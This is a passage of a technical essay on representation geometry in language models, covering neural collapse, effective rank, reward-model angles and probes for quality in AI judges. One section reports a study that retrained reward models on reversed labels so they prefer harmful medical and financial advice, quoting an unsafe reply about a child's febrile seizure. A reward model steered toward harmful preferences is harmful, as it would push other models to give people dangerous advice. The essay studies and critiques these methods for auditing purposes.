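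The experiments support the storage account for one part of the variance. In four models, Abrahao estimated how much information context gave about the choice within each category. Categories where context was more informative had token means further apart. This held in all 16 combinations of model and categorization method. One model's information estimates also predicted the spread in another model, with a median rank correlation of 0.76, so the result isn't just a restatement of each model's own geometry.

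The total spread within a category, however, showed no consistent relationship with this information. The evidence is therefore good for the spread between tokens, which is 4% to 13% of the variance, but much weaker for the far larger spread within each token. The spread within each token probably stores context, since the model must represent many possible continuations at once, but these correlations don't establish what it stores.

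### Category structure during training

Abrahao also followed these shares through training. In Pythia models, the between-category share started at about 3%, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first 512 steps, and then fell to about 6%. In four of the six sizes with usable data, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In OLMo-2-1B, from another family of open models, the share rose from 0.2% to 20.1%, fell to 8.3%, and was 10.8% at the end of the main training run. Abrahao set four criteria before running the OLMo-2 analysis, and three were met.

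OLMo-2 showed the same late rise when Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech instead of using the original categories. Those categories came from clustering the final version of each model, so they would naturally fit later versions better, which could have made the rise an artefact.

In both accounts, category structure forms early and then weakens, but it kept fading in the artificial languages and partly returned in real models. The difference in training could explain this. A transformer that sees 800 unambiguous examples 10,000 times can approach zero loss by separating the labels, whereas a model learning from varied, ambiguous text still needs categories. No one has tested this explanation by changing the amount of repetition or ambiguity in a real training run.

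### Effective rank and its phases

Another way to describe geometry ignores classes altogether and asks how many directions the representations fill. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the total variance along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. The effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

It equals the number of directions when they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 when a single direction has nearly all of it. Eigenspectrum decay describes how quickly the variances shrink. If the variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−α), a larger α means a faster decline. With four directions:

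| α | Relative variances | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 2.43 |

The representations of a fully collapsed classifier with four equally common grades would have an effective rank of 3, because their simplex spreads equally in three directions. A single cloud of points spread equally in three directions would have the same effective rank, so the measure can't show whether the points form groups.

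In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked both measures in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases. At first the representations shrank onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold. Finally it fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions.

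During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of an n-gram model, which predicts a token from how often it followed the preceding few tokens in the training text. Li and colleagues call this resemblance distributional memorisation. They measured it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the n-gram model relied on four or fewer preceding tokens in 72% of cases. The resemblance peaked late in the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the models' improvement on TriviaQA came afterwards, during the contraction.

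N-gram statistics are a crude rule that carries over to new text, unlike memorised labels. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also improved in both phases. So we can't conclude that expansion indicates memorising and contraction indicates learning. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

They also reproduced the phases in a simple linear model, but only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. So two of the conditions that prevent neural collapse seem to help cause this pattern. Common classes separate first, and rare ones later have to share the existing directions.

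Training after the main text-prediction stage changes the geometry again. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, effective rank rose both during training on example answers and during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for results that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a math problem.

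Li and colleagues compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on a set of competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The later model did better with 16 attempts but worse with 256. The contraction came with greater reliability but a narrower range of solutions, so a lower effective rank isn't simply a sign of greater ability.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with different settings and measured the effective rank of the readout's weights. The best models often had a high effective rank, but among 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss, it ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches (more examples per weight update) and stronger weight decay raised effective rank without reliably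 improving performance.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined other measures of the weights and the final-layer representations, and none reliably predicted performance. Their models had at most 75 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who mostly follow a single training run, in which geometry and ability change together. Kulkarni and colleagues compare runs with different settings, as someone comparing two finished judges would, and find that much of that link disappears.

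### A model trained to recognise toxic comments

Language models might still collapse when developers train them to choose among a few labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this while investigating why retraining only a network's last layer can help with groups it handles badly. They trained BERT-Base, an older language model, to label online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or neutral. With two labels, the model no longer has more classes than dimensions, although only 11% of the training comments were toxic.

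NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. It didn't approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values for training and held-out comments were within a factor of ten of each other. Training BERT to label the logical relationship between two sentences, a task with three balanced classes, produced the same pattern.

This result calls for some caution because Hill and colleagues trained with AdamW and weak weight decay, which favour incomplete collapse in image classifiers too. They also appear to have measured more than a classifier normally reads. They represented each comment with 168,960 numbers (768 for each of 220 tokens), but a standard BERT classifier reads a single list of 768, which could have collapsed further than the full set did. The result is good evidence that a useful text classifier need not collapse throughout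 its last layer, but weaker evidence about whether the vector it uses to compute its answer collapses.

### What missing collapse means for a judge

Premise 1 holds for language models only in a loose form. Training gives them a definite geometry, but most of it comes from predicting text, and a model prompted to grade essays may never have trained on graded examples. Even if it has, vocabulary size, ambiguous contexts and the choice of optimiser can prevent collapse whether or not the model judges well. The absence of collapse therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it is almost no evidence of how well the model judges.

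A model can have the relevant information even when differences between categories account for only a small share of the variance in its representations. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy on SciQ went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Almost everything the model needed for these questions was available in the other directions.

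Information about quality could likewise lie along a direction with very little variance, and neither NC1 nor effective rank would reveal it. The same uncollapsed space can also represent length, topic and style. To find out whether a language model represents quality, an investigator has to look for a direction that tracks quality specifically, and models trained to produce scores are the natural place to start.

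## The geometry of scores, grades and preferences

Quality labels such as "fair", "strong" and "exceptional" have an order, unlike object classes such as "dog", "airplane" and "truck". The geometry that training favours depends on whether developers train a grader on named tiers, numerical scores or comparisons between two responses.

### Four tiers on a simplex

Suppose a model sorts essays into four equally common tiers (limited, fair, strong and exceptional) and has fully collapsed. Every pair of centred class means then has a cosine of −1/3. If each mean has length r, the squared distance between any two of them is

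‖v_j − v_k‖² = r² + r² − 2r² × (−1/3) = (8/3)r²

Every distance is therefore about 1.63r, and the exceptional tier is as far from the strong tier as from the limited one. A layout that respected the order could put the tiers on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3:

| Pair of tiers | Distance on the simplex (r = 1) | Distance on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, such as strong and exceptional | 1.63 | 2 |
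| Two steps apart, such as fair and exceptional | 1.63 | 4 |
| Limited and exceptional | 1.63 | 6 |

The simplex fits cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability given to the correct grade. If an exceptional essay gets a probability of 0.6 for "exceptional", the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "strong" or to "limited".

Perfect collapse would therefore remove the order of the tiers from the distances between them. A linear readout could still restore that order, because it can assign any scores to the corners of a simplex. Let v_k be the corner for tier k, r its distance from the center, and s_k the desired score, with the four scores adding to zero. The readout w = Σ s_k v_k gives tier k a score of (4/3)r²s_k, so desired scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 keep their proportions. But another readout could rank "fair" above "exceptional", or produce any other of the 24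 possible orders. The simplex is equally compatible with a model that ranks the tiers and one that treats them as four unrelated categories.

For a grader, incomplete collapse could be more informative than complete collapse. If the class means stayed in order even though the loss didn't favor that order, it would have to come from something else, such as similarities between the essays. It might also come from the tier names, since a language model has probably learned that "strong" and "exceptional" have related meanings before it is trained to grade.

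The layout also depends on how developers encode the tiers as numbers. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows this for free representations and squared-error loss. The usual code gives each of four classes a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. These lists are all equally far apart, and the centred class means form a simplex. With balanced classes, examples gather at their class means under any code, but the arrangement of the means depends on the code. If the four tiers are instead coded as (−3, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the theory predicts that the means lie on a line, spaced in the same proportions, if the penalties are weak enough.

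Researchers have measured collapse on real quality tiers, but with a loss designed for ordered labels. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) used data that included cars rated in four tiers, and found that the class means fell on one line in order of rank. This result follows largely from the loss. The model computes one score from a single readout vector and compares it with thresholds between the tiers, so it can separate them along only one direction.

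A better test would use ordinary cross-entropy, which treats the classes as unordered. Such tests on quality tiers are hard to find. Gong and colleagues trained language models on four journal tiers, but they examined only the models' answers.

An experiment with robots suggests that the choice of layout can affect performance. Son, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, divided the directions in front of a robot into five classes, from far left to far right. They first trained the robot's image-processing network towards either a simplex or an ordered line, then trained the whole system to navigate. On simulated indoor routes with intersections, the robot reached its goal in 91% of trials after the ordered training, 12% after the simplex training and 17% with neither. On simpler indoor routes, the figures were 96%, 86% and 92% respectively.

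The size of this benefit is uncertain. Son and colleagues elsewhere report a maximum gain of 26 percentage points over the system without the extra training, which doesn't match the 74-point difference here. The two kinds of training also differed in more than the order of the classes. Still, it makes sense that an ordered layout helps when neighbouring classes call for similar actions. Similarly, a grader makes a smaller mistake by confusing "strong" with "exceptional" than by confusing "limited" with "exceptional".

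### When the target is a number

If the labels are scores, a developer can train the model by regression, usually by minimising the squared difference between its output and the correct score. The best geometry is easy to derive for free representations with a penalty on their length. The output is w·h + b, where h is the representation, w the readout and b a constant. Any part of h at right angles to w has no effect on the output but adds to the penalty, so the best solution removes it. The representation of an essay with predicted score s is then

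h = ((s − b)/‖w‖²) w

All the essays lie on one line, and an essay's position on the line is its score, so essays with scores of 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced. The essays form clusters only if their scores are clustered.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, call the general pattern neural regression collapse. It has three conditions. With n targets, the representations fall into a space of n dimensions, which is a line for one target and a plane for two. The readout vectors span the same space. The angles between the readout vectors depend on how the targets vary together:

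WWᵀ ∝ Σ^(1/2) − γ^(1/2) I

Here W contains the readout vectors, Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets, I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive constant smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

The researchers found all three conditions in six datasets. In one, a network estimated people's ages from about 25,000 photographs of faces, and in another, a network predicted driving speed from camera images. The pattern didn't appear without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that the pattern also occurs in layers before the last one.

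Suppose a model learns to grade essays from teachers' marks for clarity and originality, and the two marks have equal variance. According to the formula for the angles, the model's two readout vectors are perpendicular if the marks are uncorrelated. If the marks have a correlation of 0.6 and γ is close to zero, the cosine is 1/3 and the angle is about 71 degrees. The smaller angle would not by itself show that the model had discovered a relationship between clarity and originality, because teachers who raise both marks for any essay they like would produce the same angle.

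Regression collapse preserves the order of the scores, which the simplex does not, but that order comes from the labels. A network trained to predict each essay's word count would also tend to arrange the essays on a line, with the longest at one end. A line is therefore about as likely to appear in a model that has learned length as in one that has learned quality.

With several targets, collapse may even be a bad sign. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that collapsed regression models consistently did worse on new examples than uncollapsed ones. They explain this by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which points can vary. A curve on a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although describing its points takes two coordinates.

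In one simulated robot task, the six targets had an intrinsic dimension of 5.27, but the representations in a collapsed model had only 3.6. Such a model can't represent all the combinations of targets in the data. A grader with the same problem might raise and lower its marks for clarity and originality together, even when the teachers' marks for the two differ. This explanation applies mainly to graders with several criteria, because the tasks in the main experiments all had at least two targets. Among models that had not collapsed, those with lower-dimensional representations sometimes did better when data were scarce or noisy.

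### When the target is a preference

Many developers train on comparisons instead of scores, because people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score each one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score individual responses, and developers use its scores to train other models.

To build one, a developer usually starts with a language model and replaces its readout, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, with a single vector w. The reward for a response is

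r = w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α

where h is the final-layer representation at the response's last token and α is the angle between h and w. The reward is positive when α is below 90 degrees. The standard way to train the model is the Bradley-Terry loss. It takes the probability that response c beats response r to be σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and penalises the model when this probability is low for the response that the label prefers:

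loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) = −log σ(w·(h_c − h_r))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two representations in the direction of w, so it doesn't require good responses to form a cluster. The angle between the two representations also gives little information about the preference. Suppose w is (1, 0) and the preferred response is at (2, 5). If the rejected response is at (1, 5), the angle between them is about 10 degrees, and if it is at (1, −5), the angle is about 147 degrees. The reward difference is 1 in both cases. Swapping the two responses reverses the preference but leaves the angle unchanged.

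### Training a reward model to prefer harm

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) ran a controlled test of what such angles show. They started with two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. In one set of runs, they trained the models further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that the harmful response was preferred. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department, while the sound one says a medical professional needs to see the child that day.

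As a control, they trained the same models on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice, with the politer response preferred. They then tested all the models on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful responses covering eight subjects, from law to home repairs. A different language model wrote the test pairs, which makes it less likely that the reward models were recognising one writer's style.

The table shows the results for the Llama reward model. The angle is between the sound and harmful responses at the last token, and is calculated from the average cosine over pairs.

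| Further training | Angle | Harmful response scored higher | Average reward, harmful minus sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6° | 0% | −37.1 |
| Politer medical advice | 4.0° | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| Harmful medical advice | 3.5° | 87.6% | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 4.0° | 97.6% | 3.6 |

Puri and Prakash also give 95.5% as the overall rate for the model trained on harmful financial advice, but the rates for the eight subjects average 97.6%, which appears to be the correct figure.

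Training on politeness narrowed the angle by nearly the same amount as training on harm, but only the models trained on harm reversed their preferences. The same was true of the Qwen reward model. After training on politeness, its angle fell from 31.3 degrees to 8.0, and the share of pairs in which it preferred the harmful response rose from zero to 7.3%. After training on harm, the angle fell to about 11.8 degrees and the share rose to between 91.5% and 95.7%. An investigator could not tell from the narrowing alone that a model had been trained on harm rather than politeness.

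The timing fits this interpretation. After 10 of 63 training steps on harmful advice, the difference between the sound and harmful responses' angles to the readout had already shrunk by about 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model. Yet the models still preferred the harmful response in fewer than 9% of pairs. Puri and Prakash conclude that the narrowing comes from the procedure of narrow training, not from harmful content, but they have not shown that preferences need this narrowing to reverse. A test would be to prevent the narrowing during harmful training and check whether the preferences still reverse.

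The control did not isolate politeness. Its preferred responses were also 29% longer and hedged more, and 41% of them had exclamation marks, while none of the rejected responses did. After this training, the Llama model's preferences on the test pairs also correlated more strongly with hedging, which may explain some of its 9.5% rate. Even so, learning to prefer politeness along with these surface cues narrowed the angle about as much as learning to prefer harm did.

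### Reversing preferences without narrowing

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models. Supervised fine-tuning showed them only the harmful responses, as examples to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used both responses in each pair and a loss of the Bradley-Terry form, but without a separate reward readout. The reward in DPO is

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

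where π(y|x) is the model's probability of producing response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β sets the scale.

The language models don't output a reward, so the researchers counted a model as preferring the harmful response if it gave that response a higher average log-probability per token. These rates are not directly comparable with those for reward models, but the changes within each language model are informative:

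| Language model and training | Angle before | Angle after | Prefers harmful before | Prefers harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 19.0° | 51.0–56.4° | 24.8% | 66.8–71.2% |
| Llama, supervised | 19.0° | 8–9° | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 18.9° | 25.5–26.8° | 22.5% | 30.0–30.9% |
| Qwen, supervised | 18.9° | 16.8–18.3° | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% |

DPO reversed many of Llama's preferences and more than doubled the angle. Supervised training also moved Llama's preferences towards harm, but it narrowed the angle. Qwen's preferences moved towards harm too, though it still preferred the sound response in most pairs. The size of the angle does not reliably indicate which kind of advice a model prefers.

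The difference may arise because DPO adds up contributions from every token, whereas the reward model's loss acts through one vector at the last token. The reward models' narrowing was also concentrated at the last token. When the researchers averaged the Llama reward model's representations over the whole response, the angle fell only from 28.9 degrees to between 22 and 24.

### The rotation towards the readout

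The angle to the readout does follow the preference. Puri and Prakash compared the average representation of each kind of response with w in the Llama reward model:

| Further training | Sound responses to readout | Harmful responses to readout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 14.9° |
| Politer medical advice | 89.9° | 91.1° | 1.19° |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | −1.05° |
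| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −1.42° |

A smaller angle to the readout means a higher reward. The sound responses are closer to the readout in the original model and after politeness training, but after harmful training the harmful responses are closer by just over one degree.

Such a small rotation can reverse the preference because the representations are long. In the model trained on harmful medical advice, their average length is about 146 and w has a length of 0.99. The cosines with the readout are 0.0181 for harmful responses and −0.0002 for sound ones. The average difference in reward is therefore about

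0.99 × 146 × (0.0181 + 0.0002) = 2.6

This matches the figure in the earlier table of rewards because the reward is defined as w·h. When the two kinds of response have representations of nearly equal length, as they do here, the one with the smaller angle to the readout must have the higher average reward. The rotation tracks content because it is another way of expressing the model's output, so it isn't independent evidence that the model's standard is good.

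The rotation helps locate the change. Puri and Prakash trained the readout along with the rest of the model, but it turned by less than half a degree. The preferences reversed because the earlier layers placed the responses differently.

These reward models are also far from full regression collapse, in which every representation would lie along the readout. Even for sound responses in the original Llama model, the cosine is 0.21, so more than 95% of the squared length of the average representation comes from components at right angles to the readout. These components do not affect the reward, but they may contain information about quality that a probe could find.

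The retrained models show how hard it is to identify the standard a reward model has learned. The Llama model trained on harmful medical advice preferred harm in 86.0% of pairs on the other seven subjects, so it had learned more than a rule about medicine. But that rate was only 16.9% on pairs built around eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Its safety score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by 11 points without reversing. Puri and Prakash infer that it learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. It may have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, the only kind of harm in its training data. They used two reward models from the same developer and did most runs only once, so the exact rates may not carry over to other models.

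### Traces of narrow training

Narrow training can also change a model's representations in a way that looks more meaningful than a change of angle. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary web text through language models before and after narrow training. At a middle layer, they subtracted the representations before training from those after it, then averaged the differences over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

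The web text was unrelated to the training, yet the average differences revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, a technique for translating representations into words produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models tested, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data. Steering a model with the difference made it write text resembling that data.

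Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with ten times as many interactions.

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards finance whatever the input. When they removed the trace from three models, each did worse on its training data, and two did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, though sometimes the model then learned less of what it was meant to learn. Broad training for general conversation left few or no traces.

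Such a trace could easily be mistaken for a learned standard. Suppose a developer trains a model to grade research pitches in management and then finds a new direction associated with "theory", "contribution" and "rigour". If both weak and strong pitches in the training data use these words, the direction may only reflect what all the examples have in common, even though the words sound like criteria of quality. Steering with the direction could make the model write about theory and rigour, which would seem to confirm that it had learned those criteria.

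A constant trace can't rank anything by itself at the final layer. If training adds the same vector d to every representation, the difference in reward between two responses is

w·(h_c + d) − w·(h_r + d) = w·(h_c − h_r)

The trace cancels, so every preference stays the same. At an earlier layer, it might still affect how the model processes good and bad responses, because later layers are nonlinear. But the trace itself would be equally strong for both, and a standard has to distinguish them.

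An investigator can therefore check whether the new direction separates good pitches from bad ones on the same topic, and whether it is just as active on text that contains nothing to grade. The investigator can also retrain the model with unrelated material mixed in, which should weaken the direction if it only reflects content the training texts share. If the direction still separates good pitches from bad ones, it is a better candidate for a learned standard, although it could be tracking a proxy such as length.

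## What probes for quality can show

A probe can detect quality even when quality lies along a direction with very little variance, because the labels determine which directions the probe uses.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 essays that teachers have marked good or bad. The investigator runs each essay through a language model without changing the model's weights, and saves the representation at one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. A linear probe then gives each essay a probability of being good:

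P(good) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the saved representation, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry loss, and training adjusts only w and b. Training minimises cross-entropy loss on 800 of the essays, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The investigator then counts the probe's correct answers on the other 200.

The probe's accuracy on the 800 training essays means almost nothing. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters, so it can fit any labels on 800 essays, even labels assigned by coin toss, unless the representations happen to be arranged in some special way.

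Reporting only the layer where a probe scores best inflates its accuracy. If the model held no information about quality, a probe's accuracy on 100 test essays would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 29 independent layers would average about 60%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation is smaller but still present. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines that use only the prompt, and warns that margins within a couple of points of zero carry this bias. The remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does.

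The prompt-only baselines are also useful. A model computes its representation from the text, so a probe may recover anything that can be inferred from the text, including its length. If a classifier that sees only the length does as well as the probe, we learn very little about the model from the probe's success.

### Random labels

A probe's high accuracy can reflect what it has memorised, even on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

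They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, but it could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second but less selective, meaning that their accuracy falls less when the tags are random. They may be more accurate only because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

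Essays need a different control because each one occurs only once. Memorising an essay's random label can't help a probe with held-out essays, so any probe would score about 50% on them. The control has to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the topic.

Suppose the 1,000 essays cover 20 topics. In ten of them 80% of the essays are good, and in the other ten only 20% are, so a probe that detects only the topic would score 80%. Suppose the real probe scores 84%. If the investigator shuffles the grades across all the essays, a control probe scores about 50%, and selectivity is 34 points. If the investigator shuffles the grades only among essays on the same topic, the control probe can still score 80%, and selectivity falls to 4 points. The second figure is a much better estimate of how much the probe detects beyond topic.

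*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a representation from one step of a model's reasoning will help the model answer directly. Representations from earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main results beat the control.

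A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), states that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. This is too strong, because the probe in the essay example reads mostly topic and still has a selectivity of 34 points against the wrong control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues instead that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser. The control and the real task therefore call for different skills, and the difference between the two accuracies is hard to interpret on its own.

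### Description length

Another safeguard is to measure how much data a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people who both have the representations. Only one has the labels, here good-or-bad grades, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first batch without a probe, using one bit per grade. Both people then train the same probe on that batch. Each grade in the next batch takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct grade. Before each later batch, they retrain the probe on all the grades sent so far.

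With eight essays, encoding the first two grades takes 2 bits. If the probe then gives the correct grade a probability of 0.8 on the next two and 0.9 on the last four, the total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.61 = 3.25 bits. A probe that was still at chance on the third and fourth essays but also reached 0.9 on the last four would need 4.61 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needs fewer essays to predict better than chance.

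On the part-of-speech task, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% with real tags and 91.9% with random ones, which looks like a small difference. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits, which is a clearer sign that the representations are organised by grammar. But a short description only shows that labels are easy to read from the representations, and an essay's length may be easier to read than its quality. So neither random labels nor description length can rule out that a probe for quality relies on a proxy such as essay length.

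### A large model's grades in small models

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system called INSPECTOR to test whether small models represent quality even when they grade poorly. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The researchers ran the same grading prompts through four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on their hidden states to predict DeepSeek's scores.

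The table shows weighted F1 for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, with scores of 4 and 5 counted as high and the rest as low. Weighted F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The last column is for a probe trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH.

| Criterion | Test answers | Model's own grade | Probe | Probe trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the problem | 121 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
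| Logic | 98 | 51.3 | 83.7 | 62.9 |
| Informativeness | 75 | 56.3 | 85.5 | 45.0 |
| Fluency | 27 | 50.7 | 92.7 | 23.6 |
| Factuality | 34 | 58.2 | 73.4 | 62.2 |

The probes clearly beat the model's own grades on familiar data, and Li and colleagues argue from this that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than generating one. But the probes were trained on DeepSeek's scores and the prompted model was not, so some of their advantage comes from learning how DeepSeek grades. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the same scores, and it mostly did worse than the probes, but having so few examples put fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

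The test sets are small because the researchers kept equal numbers of answers at each score, and some scores were rare. For fluency on GSM8K, the test set had only 17 answers, so each one changed the accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The researchers also searched over layers, ways of averaging and types of classifier. For a few criteria, the best setting used layer 1, 2 or 3. A model is unlikely to have worked out whether a solution is consistent that early. Those probes may have picked up something superficial, or their settings may have scored best by chance.

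Li and colleagues describe the high-or-low probes as robust on new data, but the probes' ten transfer scores average only 45.6. With 40% of answers high and 60% low, a probe that labelled every answer low would score 45, and one that labelled every answer high would score 23. Two of the figures in the last column almost exactly match these values.

The probes may still have learned something general. Moving to a new dataset can shift all the representations, so that nearly every answer falls on one side of the probe's boundary even if better answers still get higher scores. A measure of ranking could distinguish this from a failure to learn anything general, but the study doesn't report one for transfer.

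Probes sometimes transfer without retraining. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes probes trained to predict whether a judge would change its verdict when two answers swapped places, and they also worked on a second benchmark. But these probes detect whether a verdict is unstable rather than whether an answer is good.

Even perfect probe accuracy would show only that small models represent the grades DeepSeek-V3 would give. The mathematics questions have known answers, so a more direct test would take solutions that DeepSeek-V3 grades wrongly and check whether the probe's output matches DeepSeek-V3's grade or the correct one.

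### Probes that beat the judge's own score

Human ratings avoid that problem. For *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries that experts had already rated. They took each model's representation just before it gave a score and used a sparse autoencoder to break the representation into components, or features. They kept the few dozen features that were active disproportionately often on highly or poorly rated summaries, and trained a linear probe on those to predict the experts' median rating.

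The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 held-out summaries, as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance):

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma probe | Qwen's score | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

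For fluency, most of the gap between what a model represents and what it reports comes from how it uses the rating scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, and the model judges were much harsher. Gemma gave the same rating as the experts only 13% of the time, but it had the order partly right, since its scores before rounding tended to be higher for the summaries that experts preferred.

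Haldar and colleagues tested this by training another probe on only the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen. Learning the experts' scale from the judge's output therefore closed about 82% of Gemma's gap and 71% of Qwen's. The remaining gaps of 0.178 and 0.208 are a fairer estimate of what the representations add. Anyone who reports that a probe beats a model's verdict should run this comparison, because only the probe is trained on the human labels.

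Their other controls are good. A probe on 13 surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached 0.138 at best. When they shuffled the expert ratings, only 2 to 6 features per criterion passed their selection test on average, compared with 42 to 87 for the real ratings.

A probe could still predict expert ratings fairly well by recognising summaries from the better summarisation systems. Sixteen systems wrote the summaries, and the same systems appear in the training and test sets. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variance in the ratings. Haldar and colleagues reply that such a probe would predict all four criteria about equally well, whereas features chosen for one criterion worked best for that criterion. This is a reasonable reply, but different systems may do well on different criteria, so a probe that recognises systems could produce the same pattern. Testing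 the probe on summaries from systems left out of training would settle the question.

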